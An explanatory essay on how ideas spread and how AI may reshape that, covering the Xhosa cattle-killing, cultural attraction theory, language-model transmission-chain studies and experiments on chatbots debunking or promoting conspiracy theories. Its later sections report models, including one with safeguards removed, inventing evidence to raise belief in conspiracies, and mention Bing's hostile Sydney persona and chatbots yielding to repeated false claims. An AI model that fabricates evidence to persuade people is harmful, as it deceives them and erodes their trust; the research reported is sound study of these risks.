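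Boyd and Richerson also describe conditions under which plainly harmful ideas can spread. People can't learn from results that arrive too late, as with smoking, which causes cancer decades after the first cigarette. Rare harm is hard to notice. If a practice ruins one person in a hundred each year, someone who watches ten practitioners for a year has about a nine in ten chance of seeing none of them ruined. People may also see a result clearly without knowing what caused it. If a successful merchant keeps good accounts, prays at dawn and wears a certain hat, an apprentice who can't tell which of these matters may copy all three.

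It also matters who passes an idea on. If children learned only from their parents, an idea that kept people from raising children would die out. But it can spread among peers, as a disease can, even if the people who hold it never have children. Boyd and Richerson use this to explain falling birth rates, a case where the only harm is to believers' genetic success. People who put off having a family to study and work are more likely to become teachers and managers, whom others then imitate.

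Most of these conditions hold for AI-tuned messages. A feed or a chatbot reaches people without going through their parents. A program that tunes messages to be shared gets feedback within hours, long before anyone knows whether acting on the message helped them.

### When people keep what a machine discovers

An experiment shows how this check can favour a machine's ideas when results are quick and clear. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, recruited 1,155 people in the United States and Britain to play a game with a counterintuitive solution. Players made ten moves through a network, and each move added points to their score or subtracted them. Players who always took the best immediate reward earned up to 2,000 points. Those who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach moves worth 400 each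 and finish with up to 2,650.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. These machines had learned the game in about five minutes through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched recordings of that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same networks alone. Every new network was different, so memorising a route did not help.

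In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to learn from. Nine of the 15 populations still had the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine play. The other six learned it and then lost it. Between 30% and 50% of human players in each generation after the first could explain the strategy in writing, which means many understood it and were not just imitating moves.

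The mixed populations' lead shrank from about 405 points in the generation that learned from machines directly to about 229 points in the last one. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts among people only if it is hard for them to find, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In their simulation, the machines' contribution did not survive if learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer.

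Players adopted the strategy mostly because of its visible score, which was accurate. They had no other evidence that deliberately losing points was sensible, and one of them wrote that picking the negative options "makes no sense, after all". People who will adopt a strange but excellent strategy because of its score will also adopt a strange and bad one if someone can inflate its score. Outside the laboratory, followers, testimonials and apparent wealth serve as scores, and all of them can be faked.

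### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, thinks that harm to believers has limited the worst ideas in history and that AI could remove this limit. The main example in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* comes from what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. In 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse reported that spirits had promised to raise the dead and bring new, healthy cattle if the Xhosa people killed their herds and destroyed their grain. Kulveit writes that they killed about 400,000 cattle, that about 40,000 people starved within a year, and that the belief died with the community it destroyed.

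*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) gives the same figures for cattle and deaths, and adds that at least 40,000 more people left home to look for food. The cattle count comes from a colonial official's letter of January 1857, four months before the killing ended, and the death count from a newspaper and a bishop, whose figures agree with Peires's own estimates. *The Xhosa Cattle-Killing Movement in History and Literature* (Offenburger, 2009) also reports hundreds of thousands of cattle and tens of thousands of deaths. Peires estimates that 85% of adult men took part. He bases this on how many men disappeared during 1857 from the seven chiefdoms the movement hit hardest, so participation across the whole country may have been lower.

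The belief was less absurd at the time than it sounds now. A lung disease that arrived on a ship in 1853 had killed around 100,000 cattle, and one chief had lost 2,400 out of 2,500. A man who expects his herd to die anyway gives up little by slaughtering it. In *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986), Peires shows that the killing closely followed the disease. The only chiefdom that refused entirely was in high country the disease never reached. Another chief held out until April 1857, after most of the promised dates had passed, and began killing when his own animals fell ill. Disease alone was not enough to cause the killing, since the neighbouring Mfengu lost most of their cattle to it and almost all of them refused to join. The Xhosa had also lost a series of wars to the British, and much of their land as a result.

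Kulveit's claim that the belief died with the community is less accurate than the figures. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, more than nine million Xhosa people live in southern Africa today. The movement ended after its predictions failed repeatedly. Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for August 1856, and further disappointments followed in November, January, February and May. Each time, she and her uncle could blame the minority who had kept their cattle. Some of that minority ended the period well off and bought ploughs and wagons. This is roughly what the standard theory predicts, except that most people could see that the minority had done better only when it was too late to copy them.

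The wider tradition did not disappear either. One earlier prophet had told the Xhosa to kill their red cattle and promised that the dead would rise. Another had told them to kill their yellow and dun cattle. Both men failed, yet people kept expecting the first to return for decades after he drowned. Peires finds that prophecies of a coming redeemer stayed influential after the cattle-killing, well into the twentieth century. The instruction to kill every animal does seem to have vanished. This arguably fits Kulveit's argument better than the loss of the whole tradition would, because only the most destructive version left people unable to pass it on.

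### Ideas as pathogens

Biologists describe a similar limit on disease, the trade-off between virulence and transmission. A germ that kills its host quickly has little time to infect anyone else. Kulveit compares Ebola, which spreads poorly because it kills so many of its victims so fast, with COVID, which killed millions but left most of the people it infected alive to pass it on.

Adding deaths caused by an idea to the two-idea model shows how strong this limit could be. If an idea kills a fraction c of its holders each year, its ratio falls from b/m to b/(m + c). The false idea tuned to last had b = 0.40 and m = 0.10, so its ratio of 4 beat the true idea's 3. If it also killed more than about 3% of its holders a year, its ratio would drop below 3 and the true idea would win. If it killed more than 30%, it would die out even without a rival.

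Only harm to a belief's holders counts toward c, so a belief that leads them to kill other people adds nothing to it. Kulveit observes that the worst lasting ideologies mostly directed their violence at outsiders. The limit rules out ideas that are catastrophic for their holders, but an idea that wastes their money or makes them miserable may add little to c, as long as they keep believing it and talking about it.

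The trade-off can also fail when a germ moves between species. If a virus spreads mainly among bats and occasionally infects a person who passes it to nobody, natural selection doesn't make it milder in people. Kulveit fears that ideas could similarly move from people to AI systems. No cake recipe is a million words long or kills the cook, because until now every recipe has had to spread through human cooks. If AI systems wrote, stored and passed on most copies of an idea, the deaths of human believers would barely affect its spread, and c would drop out of the calculation.

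So far the examples are small. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited her article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper Kulveit co-wrote on how people might lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, describes Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. People did much of the copying in both cases, as they do with the Spiral Personas.

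### Faster change and fewer human hosts

The chapter on culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* places these examples in a longer argument. It adds another check to those in the standard theory, which is that people steer culture on purpose through schools, criticism and moderation. It argues that AI could weaken all these protections together because it is the first technology that could replace people in every part of cultural evolution. *Memetic Capture* (2026) makes the same argument and calls ideas' dependence on human hosts a "weak but real guardrail". *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes that dependence as already weakening, because language models can copy and recombine ideas cheaply and quickly.

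*Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that AI could generate and test ideas too fast for societies to learn which ones are harmful. This could happen even if machines did not become the main hosts of ideas. The Xhosa case supports this worry more directly than the worry about a change of hosts. The cattle-killing lasted thirteen months, which was not long enough for people to learn from the results, and competition between groups works even more slowly than that kind of learning.

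Several commenters on Kulveit's essay doubted that a change of hosts would be so dangerous. One noted that most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa people to spread, yet those ideas have not evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, as they should have if Kulveit's reasoning were right. Another asked why an idea that can do without people should be hostile to them rather than indifferent. The commenters are correct that when selection stops favouring human survival, it does not start favouring human death. A virus that reaches people only by accident may do nothing to them, or it may be as deadly as rabies.

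An idea's indifference to a group of people does little to protect them, however, when its believers want what those people have. Bradford and Qotole record in *A great debate* that the colonial government took most of the Xhosa's land after the famine. The ideas behind colonial expansion did not depend on the Xhosa to spread, and they could do the Xhosa great harm without favouring their destruction. The same could be true of ideas that spread among AI systems, if those systems came to compete with people for land or energy.

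Kulveit does not expect a repeat of the Xhosa disaster. On this view, the likelier danger is an idea that persuades people to pay machines to spread it, such as the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs and deserve its wealth. If the idea bankrupts or kills its donors, the money stops, so harm to believers would still limit its spread. The limit would be weaker than before, because donors have to be solvent but not happy or well informed, and it would weaken further if machines came to earn and own most of the wealth. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives a related reason to think people will matter for some time, which is that they will, at least at first, decide which AI systems get computing power.

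Other commenters disagreed about how much people would notice the harm. One thought that visible suffering among early adopters would limit an idea's spread, unless the whole world adopted it at once or the damage came late. Another pointed out that toxic immortality elixirs lasted for centuries in China while handwashing caught on only recently, so effects on health never had much influence on which practices spread. This commenter expected the ideas that spread among AI systems to be the ones those systems are most inclined to repeat, which might be very strange and serve neither the systems' interests nor anyone else's. On that view, a creed of human surrender is less likely, but there is no reason to expect ideas that are good for people.

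Another commenter objected that ideas already spread on social media whether or not their believers are sane or successful, and civilisation has survived. The commenter guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe from such ideas was about 10% if people had trustworthy AI advisers, and thought milder harm likely. Kulveit answered a related argument, that wealth would protect people from bad ideas, by pointing to very rich people with very odd beliefs. Money helps people get what they want, but culture partly determines what they want. Kulveit said that if the Xhosa had voted, "they would have voted to kill the cattle".

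## The view that ideas settle where minds find them easy to rebuild

Memetics and the standard theory both treat learning from others mainly as copying, with some errors. Cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber outlined in 1996, starts from the observation that people often rebuild ideas instead of copying them. Someone who hears a story remembers part of it, fills the gaps from what they already know, and later tells their own version. The story can change at every telling yet stay recognisable for centuries, as long as most people change it in similar ways. The theory's supporters use the term "cultural attractors" for the forms towards which people tend to change an idea.

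Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. Students usually write the correct spelling in their notes because they already know the word. If they copied faithfully, they would write down the error and pass it on to anyone who borrowed the notes. Something similar happens when a child learns what "red" means. Whatever samples adults point at, the child's colour vision makes one shade stand out as the best example. Colour vision is much the same in everyone, so speakers end up agreeing on that shade. They agree less about "crimson" and "indigo", because colour vision doesn't make one shade stand out for those words.

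Attractors can also come from outside the mind. Builders of dry stone walls cannot copy each other stone by stone, because no two stones are alike. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the technique's stability around the world partly to gravity and to what different kinds of stone allow. Morin, whose book *How Traditions Live and Die* (2016) developed the theory, presents it as a way to take individual cognition as seriously as possible.

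### Why retelling erases differences

Suppose listeners score how frightening a story is from 0 to 10, and people find it easiest to remember and retell at 8. Each teller moves the story 30% of the way from the version they heard towards 8. Then

score after n retellings = 8 + 0.7ⁿ × (starting score − 8)

Since 0.7ⁿ shrinks towards zero, the starting score matters less with every telling.

| Retellings | Dull version | Terrifying version |
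|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

The two versions start 10 points apart and finish 0.3 apart because the tellers all move the score toward 8. If they changed it up or down at random, the versions would drift and the story would have no stable form.

Experiments with people have produced this pattern. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe a 2007 experiment in which each participant learned a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations, the chains settled on a rising straight line, whatever relation the first person had seen. A theorem from the same year shows more generally that if each learner reasons by Bayes's rule from the previous learner's output, the chain ends at whatever the learners expected before they saw any data.

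This is a difficulty for memetics, because selection can build up a feature only if the versions that have it pass it on. Suppose a version at 10 spreads slightly better than one at 8. Its descendants drift back to 8 within a few retellings and lose the advantage, unless the advantage is large enough to overcome the drift.

An idea can also become dominant without being copied more than its rivals. Claidière and colleagues imagine English speakers who borrow the Latin word "data" and pronounce it "dar-ta" or "day-ta". At each step, each speaker leads five others to say it the same way, so copying alone would never change the shares. But each "dar-ta" speaker also leads four people to say "day-ta", which fits English sounds better, while the reverse change is forty times rarer. "Day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand and stabilises at 86%. They conclude that selection is the special case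 of attraction in which nearly every item produces only more of its own kind.

Similar items can even follow one another without any copying. One person's laughter sets off another's, but nobody learns how to laugh that way. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argues that two items can be nearly identical and causally linked without being a case of memetic inheritance. In his view, memeticists use faithful copying to explain why culture is stable, when the fidelity itself needs explaining. Spiral Personas raise the same question about copying, since they may spread through seeds or come straight from a model's training.

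### The memeticists' reply

Boudry (2018), in *Replicate After Reading*, accepts much of this but defends the idea of replication. Boudry distinguishes evoking information from extracting it. The lecturer's misspelling evokes a spelling that the student already had. Someone who reads an unfamiliar mathematical proof also has to rebuild it, perhaps in different words or another language, but extracts the information from the page and could not have produced it from a hint. Boudry therefore defines replication as the passing on of information, even if the wording changes, and thinks we need the concept to explain adaptations that accumulate over generations.

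The witch hunts give Boudry some support. People in Holland did not imagine large sabbats as readily as people in Trier did, but they should have if such sabbats were just the easiest thing for a frightened mind to imagine. The idea seems to have come from what people read, though general expectations about secret enemies may have helped keep it stable afterwards.

Most researchers now accept that copying and attraction can both matter, but disagree about how much. The two are hard to tell apart in historical records. If a folktale becomes more memorable over time, tellers may have picked the most memorable version to repeat, or each may have made their own version more memorable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the same features of human memory could cause both.

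### What this means for tuning

Suppose a program finds that first readers react most strongly to the terrifying version of the story, at 10. After five retellings, the story has moved 83% of the way to the attractor, so most of the effect the program measured has disappeared. A version tuned to 8 would survive retelling intact, but then the program would only have found what people were already inclined to say. If attraction is strong, tuning mostly finds existing preferences and does little to create new ones.

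Sharing a post, however, copies it exactly, so the text can circulate indefinitely without moving towards an attractor. People rebuild the idea only when they put it in their own words or act on what they remember. A campaign can also keep sending the original, so that its audience never depends on retellings. Both methods make the idea less independent, because it needs the platform or the campaign to keep it from changing.

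A slower method is to move the attractor. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, argues that the beliefs people already hold filter the ones they meet later. Americans who accept that humans are changing the climate also tend to favour gun regulation, although neither belief implies the other, and Jansson attributes such pairings to history and to links with other beliefs. Someone who wanted an unnatural idea to last could therefore begin by spreading beliefs that make it seem natural. This would be hard to tune with a program, because the early steps might have no visible effect on the target idea for years.

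Attractors can be false. Students correct a misspelling because they know the right answer, but where people's background knowledge is wrong, the same process makes a correct statement wrong. A child who learns that the tilt of the Earth causes the seasons may later explain that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, because being nearer a fire makes you warmer. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 paper that explains the popularity of bloodletting by mental mechanisms common to all people. Sperber and others think that people check claims and their sources, a habit called epistemic vigilance, but a false idea that is easy to rebuild can still pass a careless check.

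### How a weak preference can decide the outcome

Even a weak attractor can decide which version of an idea prevails. *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, by Acerbi and de Courson, models a population in which everyone holds version A or version B of an idea. At each step people copy others, and a small share of them switch to A because they prefer its content. If people copy at random, copying favours neither version on average, so the preference decides the result. When 1% switch at each step, B loses half its holders in 69 steps and 90% of them in 229.

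People may also prefer to copy a prestigious few. In the model, this makes A take over faster, even when the preference for A is weak. The few are no more likely than anyone else to hold A, but copying them makes the shares of A and B swing more widely by chance. A swing that carries everyone to A is permanent, while a swing to B doesn't last because people keep leaving B.

Conformity can protect an established majority. Suppose everyone holds either idea A or idea B, and at each step each person looks at three others and adopts whichever idea most of them hold. If 10% of B's holders also switch to A at each step, A still settles at about 14% of the population unless it starts above 36%. If more than 12.5% switch, A takes over completely, even from a large B majority. A preference for A could therefore strengthen for years with little visible effect and then overturn the majority quite suddenly.

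A chatbot that slightly favours one version of an idea across millions of answers and summaries would act like the preference in this model. Readers might not notice the bias in any single answer. But the result holds only if the bias is steady and nothing else pushes steadily the other way. If AI moves 1% of people to A at each step while an ordinary human preference moves 3% of A's holders back to B, random copying leaves A at 25%. Companies also replace their models often, so a quirk of one model may not last long enough to matter, and a bias shared by many companies' models is more worrying.

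The model also assumes that social influence doesn't favour any particular version of an idea, whereas a campaign's influence does. Acerbi and de Courson mention a 2002 model in which social influence always pushed towards the same version, as it would if someone paid every popular account to repeat one claim, and it completely determined the outcome. So weak preferences decide where a culture drifts when nobody is steering it, but a persistent campaign can overrule them for as long as it continues. The same would be true of a small, steady preference for true claims.

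### Language models playing the telephone game

Researchers can test whether AI has such steady biases by having it retell things. The usual method is the transmission chain, a controlled version of the telephone game that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced to study memory. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces its later use in research on cultural evolution, where chains of learners have turned unstructured material into structured languages and music.

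Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 the material from five earlier experiments on people. They asked it to summarize a text, then to summarize its own summary, for three rounds in each of five chains per experiment. ChatGPT kept the kinds of content that people keep. It favored details that fitted gender stereotypes over ones that didn't, and social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, over the weather. In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept more bad events than good ones. The story also mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, and ChatGPT tended to describe him as a thief rather than a helper.

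The size of the effect varied widely, from about 6 percentage points for stereotypes to 52 for warnings of danger, such as a shoe strap that could cause a sprained ankle, in the researchers' statistical models. Most of the change happened in the first summary. The researchers believe the biases came from the training text, since human preferences had already influenced what people wrote and kept. Unlike the people in the original study, though, ChatGPT favoured gossip over other social information.

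Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains to look for attractors. They used six models and 20 human-written texts, and told each model to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Every combination had five chains of 50 steps. Software scored each version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its first one:

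final score = I + s × initial score

The slope s corresponds to 0.7ⁿ in the frightening story. If s is 0.2, texts that began 10 points apart end 2 apart. The attractor lies at I/(1 − s), where the initial and final scores are equal, and its strength is 1 − s.

All the combinations had an attractor by this definition. The attractor for toxicity was the strongest and was close to zero. Freer tasks had stronger attractors, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Where the texts ended up depended on the model. GPT-3.5 made them shorter on average, for example, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. The first step did not reliably predict the end of the chain, since Mistral's texts began less toxic than those of a small Llama model but were more toxic after nine steps. This differs from the ChatGPT result, probably because summarizing leaves less to change once the text is short.

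The definition is loose, though, because a slope near zero shows only that a chain's later texts no longer depend on where it started, not that they have settled in one place. In some tasks the Llama models' texts split into a positive group and a negative group, and a single attractor calculated for both could fall where there were few texts.

### What newer models do to a message

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and a more recent experiment found a different tone. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran each text through 100 chains of 100 steps, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The only instruction was to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A news article about libraries began with 26 facts and ended with about nine, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations and expressions of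 doubt usually vanished within a few steps.

The same experiment gave unusually clear evidence that a text's level of certainty has an attractor. Ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners in tones from very hesitant to absolutely sure. They began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. If Gemini did this on every subject, a well-established finding and a wild guess would reach readers sounding equally sure. The experiment doesn't show that Gemini would do so, because the ten texts differed only in tone and gave the model no reason to treat one as better supported than another.

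Emotion also moved towards a common level. Disgust in posts about changing jobs was still recognisable in only 4% of chains, and 61% had become hopeful. Anger and anxiety mostly lasted until the final step, when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to address a human reader. That request cut the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%, and over half sounded hopeful.

This may not contradict ChatGPT's preference for bad news, because the earlier experiment counted which details survived, while the later one had a language model judge the overall tone. Training models to be helpful may also explain some of the difference in results. Whatever the cause, a falsehood tuned to spread through outrage would probably lose much of its force by the time a chain like this one delivered it to a person.

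The researchers also had about 200 people per study read either an original text or the version the chain produced. Readers found the retold versions more polished and credible but less balanced between viewpoints, and they remembered fewer facts from them. Retelling might therefore make a false claim sound less outraged and more authoritative. Which change matters more probably depends on whether the claim succeeded because people shared it or because they believed it.

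### Whether machine attractors would replace human ones

Machine and human attractors coincide in some respects. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put competing political arguments into one text, arguments that earlier research had found persuasive to people kept 25% of their content, while weaker ones kept 14%, with almost no difference between the two sides of the issue. In other respects the attractors diverge. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes research in which models answered about 77% of factual questions about Indian culture correctly in English but did not reliably use that knowledge when they wrote stories.

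Different companies' models also seem to share some attractors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models soon began alternating between two similar wordings, and the pattern persisted when the researchers switched between models from three companies during a chain. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes related convergence when models repeatedly rewrite code. These attractors concern form more than belief. If language models also share biases about content, replacing one with another would not remove those biases, and the steady push in Acerbi and de Courson's model would be more realistic.

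People will still do some of the retelling. If machines pull the earlier story towards 4 as strongly as people pull it towards 8, at 30% per retelling, and the two take turns, the story eventually alternates between 5.6 and 6.4. With five machine retellings for each human one, it moves between 4.2 and 5.4. It then stays closer to the machines' 4, but each human retelling moves it part of the way back towards 8.

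*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that AI-only story chains began with the most variety and then converged, while networks that mixed people and AI overtook them in variety over later generations.

Human attractors could change, since they depend partly on what people have already learned. A generation that gets most of its explanations from chatbots might find the machine's version the easiest to rebuild. Machine attractors may change too, because later models train on text that earlier ones wrote. Guo and colleagues retrained two small models on their own output for ten generations. Sentences with similar meanings at first became more alike in form, which makes a language easier to learn, but this regularity later declined. It lasted when the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that best conveyed information to another model, but not when they kept a random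 70%. If people discard machine text that fails to inform them, they may similarly keep machine retelling useful, though text can convey a false idea as clearly as a true one.

The people who train a model have a more direct influence. Perez and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and found that this training had moved the attractors for length and difficulty and strengthened the one for low toxicity. Nobody has shown that training can also move an attractor for a contested belief. If it can, a company or government that controls a widely used model would have less need to tune individual messages, because the model would pull everyone else's messages towards the form its owner preferred.

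## The view that true claims have an advantage

Attractors, prestige and feedback loops can favour an idea whether or not it is true. On a fourth view, being true helps an idea spread by raising its growth rate b or lowering its loss rate m. The truth advantage is how much better a true claim spreads than a false one, given equal effort. If the advantage is large, anyone who tunes falsehoods will lose to an opponent who tunes truths equally well. If it is close to zero, the winner will probably be whoever has more money, better models or fewer scruples.

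### Why people may be hard to fool

Sperber and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argue from evolution that people must have some protection against being misled. If listeners believed everything they heard, speakers would gain by lying, listeners would do better to ignore them, and communication would collapse. Yet people still listen to each other. Sperber, Mercier and their co-authors think this protection comes from epistemic vigilance, in which listeners compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume.

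People apply such checks to machines too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. It had less success with people who saw it as politically biased. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that someone a chatbot moves in one direction will probably also meet persuasion in the other direction, and that whatever led them to their old belief is still there.

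Vigilance alone does not favour truth, because people may reject a true claim that conflicts with their false beliefs. The view also needs the premise that true claims have more and better evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) explain what would follow in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Language models have made arguments so easy to produce that each side can have as many as it wants, so the quality of the arguments should decide which side wins. If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, AI would help true claims spread.

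AI has also made claims easier to check. The philosopher Dan Williams, whose essay the news site Hvylya summarises, argues that chatbots can "rapidly deploy encyclopaedic knowledge to answer people's idiosyncratic questions", and do so patiently and without condescension. He thinks social media helped populists by exposing voters to views that elites had kept out, and that chatbots now move opinion back towards expert consensus. That would resemble the small, steady push in Acerbi and de Courson's model. Williams concedes that experts are often biased and wrong, so the push favours truth only where the experts are right.

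A chatbot can fail as a fact-checker when a user keeps repeating a false claim. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test in which researchers did this with seven language models. The most resistant model agreed with the falsehood in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. Users may also be too trusting. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

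Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives a different reason to expect honest persuasion to do well. The easiest way to get people to do something is to convince them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it's true. Lyndon Johnson, as Democratic leader in the US Senate, treated all 203 committee seats as open to trade and arranged swaps that gave senators seats they valued more. He gained enormous influence this way, although many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more such deals.

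Binder does not find this reassuring. Each person may gain from a deal while the deals together give the AI more power than those people want it to have. The argument also applies best to choices whose results people soon see for themselves. A senator finds out fairly quickly whether a new committee seat is worth having, but most people will never find out for themselves who killed President Kennedy.

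### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists often treated conspiracy theories as the standard example of beliefs that evidence cannot change. On this account, people hold them to satisfy a need for certainty, control or uniqueness, which facts do not meet. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and a standard rebuttal may not mention the evidence that convinced them.

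The researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and explain why they found it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's explanation in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a gap of 16.8 points on a 100-point scale. More than a quarter of the first group ended up below the midpoint, meaning they now thought their theory was more likely false than true. A second experiment produced a gap of 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Most of the effect remained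 even if they assumed that everyone who didn't reply had returned to their old belief. This suggests a very low loss rate over two months, though people hold such theories for years.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In 1.2% of cases, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on people. The AI did not significantly reduce belief in these. We would expect this if true claims had an advantage, but there were so few cases that the estimate is compatible with a large rise or fall in belief.

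In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an editorial expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis applied the screening criteria differently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size, which the journal was still evaluating when it published the notice. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

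Other experiments also make it unlikely that the effect came from those errors, though its size varies. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested theories about COVID-19, which people may care about more than the Kennedy assassination. Belief fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group, about half the gap in the first American experiment. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI talk to 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election, and the firmest believers changed their minds the most. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them.

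In all these experiments, the AI argued for what the evidence supported. They show that true claims can persuade, but not that they persuade better than false ones. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledged in 2024 that this comparison had yet to be made. Researchers would need to have the same AI argue for the conspiracy theory as well.

### When the same AI argues the other side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. Because participants were unsure, the AI had similar room to raise or lower their belief, and the study avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the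 theories false and 2% true. In three of the four experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference well within the range of chance. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

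In the third experiment, GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, and the fourth used newer models from four companies. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, for every model that mostly followed its instructions.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
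| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Claude was better at promoting conspiracies and Gemini at debunking them. Across the three newer models in the table, belief rose by an average of 20.1 points when the models promoted a conspiracy and fell by 20.3 when they debunked one. The newer models moved people further than GPT-4o did, but they also wrote about twice as much, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better arguments rather than more of them.

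The averages don't show how many people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues found the same pattern with the newer models. They interpret this to mean that promotion persuades many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking persuades a smaller number to give it up. Large shifts may matter more for whether an idea takes hold. Someone who goes from 55 to 65 is still unsure and probably won't try to convert anyone, whereas someone who goes from 55 to 10 is now unlikely to become a believer.

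Participants did not seem to notice which AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they judged the two AIs about equally unbiased. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and found it less adversarial. But in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations where the AI did as instructed, participants rated the debunking AI higher. The paper does not explain this contradiction, and its abstract reports only the first result, so neither result is safe to rely on.

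After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. These conditions strongly favored the correction, which came within minutes from a model with access to the whole conversation and the first AI's instructions. Outside an experiment, a correction may arrive months later or not at all, and the source of the false claims rarely admits to misleading people.

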